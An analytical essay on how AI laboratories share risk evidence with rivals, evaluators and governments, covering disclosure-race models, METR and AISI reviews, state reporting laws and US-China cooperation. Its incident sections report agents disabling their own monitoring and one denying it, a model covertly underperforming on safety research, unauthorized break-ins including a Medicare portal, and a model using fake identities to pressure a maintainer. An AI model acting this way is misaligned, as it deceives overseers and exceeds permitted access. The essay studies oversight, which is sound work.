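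Some reward can still be useful, because A doesn't count the harm to others. In the example, B would lose 100 in an accident, four times what A would lose, so A warns too rarely. The best reward is 1.725, which nearly doubles the number of accidents that warnings prevent. If A itself had enough to lose from an accident, the best reward would be zero. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, by Bobtcheff and co-authors, also finds that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best, but for a different reason. In its model, firms compete to be first to invest in a risky project, and the subsidy helps by making their disclosure policies less alike.

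A small reward may also prevent a second equilibrium in which nobody warns. If B assumed that only an advanced laboratory would warn, it would speed up after any warning. Even a laboratory with no lead would then lose 1, more than the 0.75 it gains from warning without a reward. Every laboratory would therefore stay silent, and B would never find out that it was wrong. Ding thinks this outcome is implausible because laboratories that aren't advanced have the least to fear from pursuit, so B should suspect that a surprise warning came from one of them. A reward that raised the value of a warning above 1 would rule out this equilibrium.

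### Telling defenders without telling the rival

A could instead send its evidence to defenders confidentially. If a confidential report reached every defender and never leaked, it would be better than a public warning on every measure in the model. Ding considers a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders and so cuts the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3.

Suppose A can use either channel and gets a reward of 3.25 for using one. A public warning is worth 4 to A and a confidential report 3.75. An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting in confidence but avoids the risk of B speeding up, which would reduce its payoff by 3. If B sped up after more than one public warning in twelve, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence, and B would have no reason to speed up. If B sped up less often than that, every advanced laboratory would go public, and B would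 want to speed up every time. In equilibrium, B therefore speeds up after one public warning in twelve, or about 8%, down from 61% without the confidential channel.

Of 700 advanced laboratories with evidence, 147 now warn in public and 72 report in confidence. The 98 other laboratories that report all do so in public. Advanced laboratories still issue 60% of public warnings. Judging by that share, the confidential channel would seem to have had no effect on public warnings, but B now responds to them much less often.

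The next table uses Ding's formulas to compare the channels, again for 100,000 cases.

| Channels available | Accidents prevented with no reward | Accidents prevented with a reward of 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Public only | 20 | 24 |
| Confidential only | 17 | 125 |
| Both | 24 | 159 |

Adding the confidential channel matters little without a reward, because few laboratories then report through either channel. It matters much more when laboratories are paid to report. If both channels carry the same reward, a larger reward no longer increases pursuit, because A's choice between them depends only on how many more defenders a public warning reaches.

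The model is also a reason to be careful with compulsory publication. If every laboratory had to publish its evidence, B would treat each warning as a random pick and always speed up. In the example, this would cause 200 more accidents than having no warnings. Requiring every laboratory to report through the narrower confidential channel would prevent 400.

### How far to trust the example

Ding chose these figures as illustrations, not estimates, and some of the results depend heavily on them. For example, if pursuit raised the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 4, warnings would not be harmful at any reward, because defenders would always do more good than pursuit did harm.

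Some evidence supports the basic mechanism. Ding cites a 2025 study by Heinle and colleagues, who found that firms' short-term earnings forecasts also give some indication of their long-term prospects, and that this attracts investment from rivals. But in that study firms with better prospects had more reason to issue forecasts, whereas the advanced laboratories Ding describes have more reason to stay silent. AI laboratories also seem to react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI reported that it began trying to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumours were about mathematics and included no warning of danger, so they could only encourage a rival.

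Real warnings often reveal more than Ding's do. Anthropic published a summary of benchmark results alongside its warning about Claude Mythos Preview, so competitors didn't have to infer the model's abilities. Ding says public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Suppose a warning showed B exactly how far A had got, instead of only hinting at it. B would then pursue every advanced laboratory that warned and none of the less advanced ones. With Ding's numbers and a reward of 3.25, only 8% of advanced laboratories with evidence would warn, but so would 33% of less advanced ones, because they would no longer fear pursuit. Warnings would prevent 48 accidents, compared with 24 when they only hint at capability. Without a reward, advanced laboratories would never warn, and showing capability directly would reduce the number of accidents prevented from 20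 to 11. Showing capability directly therefore isn't always worse than hinting at it, but fewer of the laboratories most likely to find dangers would warn.

Reports made through the confidential channel also must not leak. In the example, only advanced laboratories use the channel, so a leaked report would prove to B that A was advanced, whereas a public warning would not. B would then gain 4 by speeding up. If laboratories expected leaks, some would probably report nothing.

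In the model, B can't respond to a warning by making its own systems safer, though real rivals might. Ding cites work by August and colleagues (2025) in which sharing signals about a cyber threat can lead rivals who had underestimated it to invest more in resilience. If B spent more on safety as well as speeding up, the warning would do less harm than Ding calculates.

### When progress discourages a rival

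Ding also assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were unbeatable, news of it would make B less willing to invest, so A might be glad to reveal it.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models a race between two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. When the firms can see each other's progress, a firm with no breakthrough works less hard once its rival has one, because it is now behind. A firm that already has one breakthrough works harder once its rival catches up. If firms care as much about the future as the present, Kocourek's equations imply that the firm that falls behind cuts its effort by about 30%, and the firm that is caught raises its effort by about 76%.

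Suppose a firm can keep its first breakthrough secret or prove it to its rival without giving away how it was done. Revealing the breakthrough discourages a rival that is still behind, but encourages one that has already caught up or soon will. Kocourek finds that a firm reveals its breakthrough at once only if the research is hard enough that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If the research is easy, neither firm ever reveals anything. Once one firm has revealed its success, the other never does, because that would only encourage a competitor that is already level.

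Ding describes two later models of the same motive, both from 2026. Kocourek and Kováč study when revealing progress makes a rival give up. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones, which discourage a rival by showing that it is further behind but encourage it by showing that the project can work. They find that firms disclose when the discouraging effect is stronger. A proven warning about an AI system might also encourage rivals, since it shows that someone has built a system with that capability.

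A firm in these models speaks up to slow its rival down. Ding's laboratory publishes a warning because it wants the defenders to act, even though it expects the warning to speed its rival up. So B can't assume that a laboratory that publishes a warning is confident of its lead.

Drug development provides evidence of both reactions. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, studied how companies responded when a competitor disclosed that it had started an early clinical trial. Companies invested less in the same area of medicine if the competitor was strong there, and more if it was weak. A company may see little point in competing with a strong rival but think it can still beat a weak one.

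Zhang's results support the idea that disclosures change what rivals do, but they don't fully fit Ding's assumption that the advanced laboratory is the one worth chasing. In Zhang's data, a strong competitor's news discourages others. The difference may be how hard the leader is to catch. A lead of a few months might provoke rivals, while a lead of several years might discourage them. Starting a drug trial also isn't a warning of danger, and one company's failed trial wouldn't harm its competitor the way an AI accident might harm both laboratories.

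### When firms hide a breakthrough

B might respond to news of A's progress by changing its method as well as its pace. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose development with the old technology takes 2.5 years on average. On average, finding the new technology takes a year and developing the product with it takes another. Both firms start by looking for the new technology because that route is quicker overall.

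If A finds the new technology first and B knows, B has a 25% chance of winning by continuing to look for it and a 29% chance by switching to the old technology, so B switches. If B doesn't know about A's discovery, it can't respond this way.

A could patent its discovery and sell B a licence, which would let both firms use the faster method. But B would also learn from the patent that it should switch. That would give B a better alternative to buying a licence, so A couldn't charge as much for one. Kim and Poggi find that firms keep their discoveries secret if the prize for winning is very large and the law gives strong protection to a firm that had already made the same discovery independently. With a moderate prize, they patent and license the technology even if that protection is strong.

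Kim and Poggi treat secrecy as harmful because it slows innovation, but slower innovation might be a benefit in a race that endangers everyone. B's switch also suggests that revealing progress is risky because a laboratory that learns it is behind may abandon a careful approach for one that promises quicker results.

### Whether rivals should know where they stand

A warning gives B a one-sided hint about A's progress. A separate question is whether a race is safer when each side knows how capable the other is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state decides how much of its research capability to devote to safety, which leaves less for winning. The winner uses the technology, and if it has devoted too little to safety, a disaster may harm both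 states.

If the states learn that they are far apart in the race, the leader can be careful with less risk of losing. If they learn that they are close, each may cut back on safety to get ahead. Which effect matters more depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves a state's chance of winning.

In the extreme case, the better performer always wins and each state thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. It can put up to 1 of that into safety, and the amount the winner puts in is the chance that it avoids a disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader can put in only as much as its lead. With a lead of 0.1 there is a 90% chance of disaster, and with a lead of 1 or more there is none. The average chance is 42%. If each state knows only its own capability,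 it puts half of it into safety, much as a bidder in a sealed auction might offer half of what an item is worth to him. The average chance of disaster is then 33%, so secrecy is safer here.

Luck matters more in less decisive races, so two closely matched states gain less by cutting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities makes these races safer overall. Overestimating a rival can be dangerous too. They cite Albert Einstein, who urged the United States to study the atomic bomb but said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

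Hidden capabilities also make it harder for rivals to slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that profit from being ahead but would both be ruined by a disaster. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as AI capabilities move further beyond what that research can handle. The firms can race or pace themselves so that capabilities never exceed that limit. Each may be willing to hold back if it expects that racing would lead the other to race too.

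The threat works only if a firm finds out soon enough that its rival is racing. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and each firm can see only what its rival had built six months earlier. A firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development, and its rival responds too late to erase it.

Whether that lead is tempting enough depends on the risk. If the risk is low, the firms race however well they can see each other. If it is high enough, they can sustain restraint whatever the delay. At intermediate risk, they can sustain restraint only if the delay is short. For example, with one set of parameters in this range, a firm gets 100 if both firms show restraint. If it races instead, it gets 91 if its rival sees this immediately and 111 if its rival never finds out. Racing is also an equilibrium in this range, even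 with no delay, so seeing each other makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track it. Ding finds that a hint of progress can provoke a rival, but Ding's model describes a different situation, in which B learns something about A once and makes a single decision, with no agreement to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps watching the other and can punish it for breaking away. News that A is advancing quickly might therefore help prevent a race between laboratories that have an agreement, but start one between laboratories that don't.

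## What outsiders have been able to check about frontier AI risk

In 2026, outside evaluators did some of what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. They tested unreleased models, read internal company records and published their findings. How much they could establish depended largely on the kind of claim.

| Claim about | What a checker needs | What the check could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Use of the model, preferably with its safeguards off | How strong the model is, and any attacks it finds |
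| Misaligned behaviour | Use of the model, logs of what it did inside the company, and records of its training | Training methods and private data |
| Strength of safeguards | Permission to attack them, from inside the company if they protect internal systems | Weaknesses that an intruder or the model itself could use |
| Pace of internal progress | Test scores of unreleased models, computing records and interviews with staff | Which research methods work, and how large the company's lead is |

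Rivals can largely check a released model's capabilities by opening an account and testing it, though safeguards will block some of the tests. Outsiders can't check the pace of research inside a company, and they can check misalignment and safeguards only in part. Anyone can look for odd behaviour in a public model or try to get round its filters, but outsiders can't see what the model did on the company's own network or whether the company's monitors detected it.

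Outsiders have checked some internal safeguards by attacking them. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A company can fix a weakness before anyone publishes it, so this kind of check need not leave the company exposed for long.

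Even with more access, outsiders can misjudge a model, because it may behave well only when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model was trained to pass it. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

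### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's April 2026 warning "fear-based marketing", but two groups could check whether it was true.

The first group was the maintainers of the software in which the model found flaws. A flaw is hard evidence because a maintainer can run the attack to see whether it works. But Anthropic couldn't show the public an unpatched flaw without also showing it to attackers. As Ding notes, it sent the details of unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else.

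The second was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any exercises at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover involves 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

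A single success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds, since 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which modeled a network that controls industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and took over the company network in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

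AISI's networks had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. By December it had built a harder network, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run. That test still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability.

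So Anthropic was right that its model was unusually good at hacking, and within eight months OpenAI had issued a similar warning about its own models. This doesn't refute Altman, because a true warning can still be good marketing. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, which suggests it was sincere, but this is weaker evidence if the exclusivity impressed customers and investors. Soon after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. It may have believed the warning, or it may not have wanted to lose those users to Anthropic.

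OpenAI couldn't have run AISI's tests itself in April, because Anthropic controlled who could use the model. OpenAI could only read AISI's results, but AISI doesn't sell a competing model and had much less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic argues in published reports that the risk from its models is low, and METR has repeatedly reviewed these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that one report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used the model, but METR thought it was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

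Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable.

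They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These judgements are compatible with thinking the risk is low. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the risk is high at 20%. If Anthropic's methods would find low risk in 95% of low-risk cases and 80% of high-risk ones, that finding reduces the chance only to 17%. If the methods would find low risk in just 10% of high-risk cases, the chance falls below 3%.

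Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts. It did leave examples out of the public version of the risk report, and those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's next project was a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for more than eleven weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't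 be surprising.

The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many tests, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. A rival can test released models but not unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. That explanation is hard to sustain once the internal models are included.

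METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts among the redacted material. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

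Anthropic's reason is plausible. A list of what slows down its research, and what no longer does, would be very useful to a competitor. Sharing secrets with an evaluator also creates another place to steal them from. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes neither exposed sensitive information. But readers can still see that Anthropic sped up, because the redactions hide only how it did so. In Ding's model, that kind of news can make a rival speed up too.

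Readers can't assume the worst about the redacted evidence, as a buyer does when a car dealer won't discuss a car's condition, because it isn't clear whether Anthropic would want to overstate or understate its progress. Faster progress might alarm a regulator but please an investor. METR has seen the evidence and found much of it open to more than one interpretation, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

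### What the access changed

METR's access exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

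The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, but without METR the public would have had only the August wording to rely on.

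METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models. It also began checking how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore still have to take on trust how much of that computing power goes to safety.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it has close social ties to the companies. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. During the November assessment, one team member disclosed having declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that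 conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR's later work addresses part of the criticism Gyges made in September. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of its models. It also published findings that embarrassed the company, which the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by the plants, rarely did. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its access to companies in future. Two and a half people also can't watch everything that happens inside a company of Anthropic's size, even if they can find a misleading sentence in a report.

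### Bad news the companies reported themselves

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one agent then denied doing so.

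These are only the cases OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. METR and Redwood had found gaps in its monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A company with better monitoring might report more incidents than a careless one, so outsiders shouldn't use these counts to rank companies by safety.

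In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and 16% in the others, without saying it was holding back. OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, but couldn't find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

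OpenAI may have published this partly because other people could have discovered it. GPT-6 Astra's customers include safety researchers, who could run similar comparisons themselves. Suppose a company loses 3 points by admitting a fault, 10 if someone else exposes it, and nothing if it stays hidden. The company does better to admit the fault if the chance of exposure is above 30%. OpenAI also needs models that will do honest safety research, and it may have wanted other laboratories to look for the same problem. The published record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

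Outsiders have more trouble discovering a computer breach if the victim doesn't notice it. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI knew in June and withheld the news from the people who most needed it, or found out only in September because its monitoring had missed the break-in for more than two months.

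Anthropic has also reported break-ins, and an outside check helped uncover one of them. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

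Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for similar misconduct by its models and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The company found no other cases as serious. An outsider reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to repeat that review, so any check on this scale has to rely on AI.

Testing can also cause incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

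### What state laws require

A legal deadline makes it harder for a company to withhold bad news for months. Three American states have passed laws setting reporting rules for frontier developers, but only California's is in force so far. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
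|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Reporting | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Similar to the other two |
| Yearly independent audits | None | None | From 2028, for large frontier developers |

California's law also protects whistleblowers, which makes it riskier for a company to hide an incident.

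Either deadline is far shorter than the time that passed before Australia heard about the Medicare breach. But a report to an American state wouldn't necessarily reach a victim abroad, and a company may argue that a breach doesn't count as a critical incident. If the deadline is counted only from when a company discovers an incident, the company also has some reason not to look very hard, like the sellers who avoid testing their products when they would have to disclose the results.

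Fines under New York's law reach $1 million for a first violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. A company that fears losing customers or facing lawsuits might prefer to pay it rather than comply, though the embarrassment of having broken the law may matter more than the money.

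Illinois goes furthest because it will require an outside auditor to examine a developer's conduct every year. The value of these audits will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors and on what the auditors can see. Safety frameworks and incident reports don't show how fast a company's research is speeding up, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate that.

### Is it a bid for favourable regulation?

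Some critics think AI companies publicise dangers to get rules that suit them. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would control the rules.

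The critics have a good case. Anthropic already writes risk reports and works with evaluators, so the new duties would cost it less than they would cost a newcomer. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of its revenue on it, while one with $500 million spends 10%. For some of its most alarming evidence, Anthropic also chose both the evaluator and the redactions. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so news that AI is speeding up its research is useful to it.

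The critics' best evidence is a leaked federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden a lot of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because of the state laws it would override. Mowshowitz thinks AI could well kill everyone, so the criticism doesn't come from a dislike of regulation.

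Anthropic's defenders can point out that a company's motives don't change what its model can do, and that AISI itself measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would lose from rules written to favour Anthropic, yet they backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. A critic could reply that all the large companies gain from keeping newcomers out, but New York's revenue threshold exempts the smallest companies from the main duties. The proposed wait might also fall hardest on whichever company was improving fastest, which could be Anthropic.

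The August risk report doesn't fit the charge that Anthropic was trying to frighten regulators very well either. A company with that aim would have said that its research was going about twice as fast, but Anthropic chose less alarming wording. It also had a reason to avoid a higher figure, which might have meant admitting that it had reached its own threshold. Both critics and defenders can therefore find self-interest in what Anthropic said, but that interest favored alarming claims at some times and reassuring ones at others.

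The charge is weakest where outsiders have tested the models, and strongest where Anthropic asks for new laws based on evidence it has redacted. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress subpoena the company and read the full METR report. Members of Congress don't build AI models, so showing them the evidence would be much less risky for Anthropic than showing it to OpenAI, provided nobody leaked it.

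## Ways to share AI risk evidence with a rival

Showing secret evidence to a rival is riskier than showing it to Congress, so laboratory A needs a way to convince laboratory B of a danger without helping B overtake A. Two governments racing to build powerful AI have the same problem.

| Route | What the rival can confirm | What else it may learn | Who must be trustworthy | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
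| Publishing an experiment | Whether the danger appears in its own models | How the sender trains and tests models | The rival's own staff | Days to months, if it has a suitable model |
| Confidential report to defenders | Very little, until they publish a fix | Little, unless the report leaks | Everyone who receives the report | Hours or days |
| Joint or parallel testing | How well the other side understands the danger | Testing methods, and gaps in the other side's knowledge | Each side's testers | Months |
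| Third party with private access | The third party's conclusions | Whatever the third party publishes or leaks | The third party | Weeks or months |
| Monitoring AI chips | Where the chips are and, eventually, what they are running | The size and rhythm of the other side's AI work | Makers of the chips and monitoring devices | Inspections could start now, but most other methods need years of research |

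### Experiments that a rival can rerun

Suppose A finds that a certain kind of training teaches a model to hide its mistakes. If A publishes the training data, tests and scoring rules, B can train one of its own models the same way and see whether it also learns to hide mistakes. B doesn't have to take A's word for the result, and it learns about its own models, which matter most to it.

B learns more from a positive result than from a negative one. In the original example, B thought there was a 20% chance of danger, and a negative result from its experiment lowered this to under 3%. That assumed any real danger would be present in the models B tested. Suppose B uses its own models and the danger is present in them in only half of the cases where it is real, perhaps because they are smaller than A's. Out of 100 cases, 10 of the 20 dangerous ones and 72 of the 80 safe ones would then give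 a negative result, so B should still put the chance of danger at 12% after seeing one.

B's staff may also have made a mistake, or A may have left out a detail. A has some reason to leave details out, since a complete recipe could show B how A trains its best models. A can instead run the experiment on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and publish that version so that B can start with the same model. If B gets A's result with the open model but not with its own, the recipe works and B's model differs from the open one. Using an open model also reveals less about A's newest system, but it can't show dangers that appear only in systems more advanced than the open ones.

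When B announces that it couldn't reproduce the danger, other laboratories shouldn't simply believe it, because B may want to discredit A's warning. They can rerun the experiment, but some experiments are too dangerous to publish. For example, the instructions B needs to get a model to design a pathogen would be just as useful to terrorists.

### Confidential warnings

If evidence is too dangerous to publish, A can send it only to the people who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed that a central coordinator collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass the important ones to government agencies and companies that could defend against those capabilities. In Ding's model, a confidential channel like this made B much less likely to speed up.

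Defenders can act on a confidential report within hours, but B can't confirm what it hasn't seen. B may not even know why A left it out. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview with defenders grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries. None of the organizations were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

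*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) gives a Chinese view of such decisions. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that frontier models pose real risks but argues that access to them depends more on political alliances than on safety records. Dong also argues that American safety terms have become tools for protecting American companies.

Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence that it was trying to shut out competitors. A company afraid of the model would also have refused, because attackers can use the same tool as defenders to find software flaws. Chinese users also benefit when maintainers fix shared software, but those fixes don't protect software used only in China.

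Laboratories can also warn each other in confidence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has published very little about how the agreement works, so outsiders can't judge whether members share their most worrying findings.

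### Testing together or in parallel

Laboratories can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. Each may notice problems that the other's tests miss. But American companies worry that cooperating will get them into trouble under antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. An agreement to pause development, for example, could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation they allow.

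Governments have more to fear from joint work. Bucknall and colleagues list several risks:

- The work may make everyone's AI more capable.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge.
- It may expose national secrets, especially if the two sides test whether models can help build weapons.
- A partner may hide a way to break into software that the two sides build together.

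Safety research has made AI more capable before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Researchers developed this method partly to make models behave as people wanted, but it also made the models more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification methods and shared safety protocols may be best suited to cooperation between rivals. A rival can learn how to check a claim about a model without learning much about how to build one. As a precedent, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union basic designs during the Cold War for devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

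In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests a rough test for sharing other techniques. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

The value of this trade depends on how much of the harm from an accident would cross the border. Suppose the technique cuts a rival's chance of a serious accident from 4% to 3%, but the extra capability does 1 unit of harm to the sharing country. If an accident would do that country 200 units of harm, sharing prevents 2 units on average and is worthwhile. If most of the damage would stay in the rival's territory and the sharing country would suffer only 50 units, sharing prevents 0.5 units on average, which is less than the harm it causes. The rival might also use the extra safety to move faster, which would reduce the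 benefit.

Sheehan more broadly proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information about threats and tests. Neither would promise anything in return for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander also want an exchange of technical knowledge rather than a negotiation, and would keep American controls on chip exports out of the discussions.

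Such talks can't prove that the other side will act. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously", the Americans can't just trust them. But a detailed conversation often shows whether officials have thought hard about a danger, because expertise is hard to fake in front of experts. Without any information, each country is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety and racing ahead.

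Besides revealing safety practices, the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials presumably realize this and may say less as a result.

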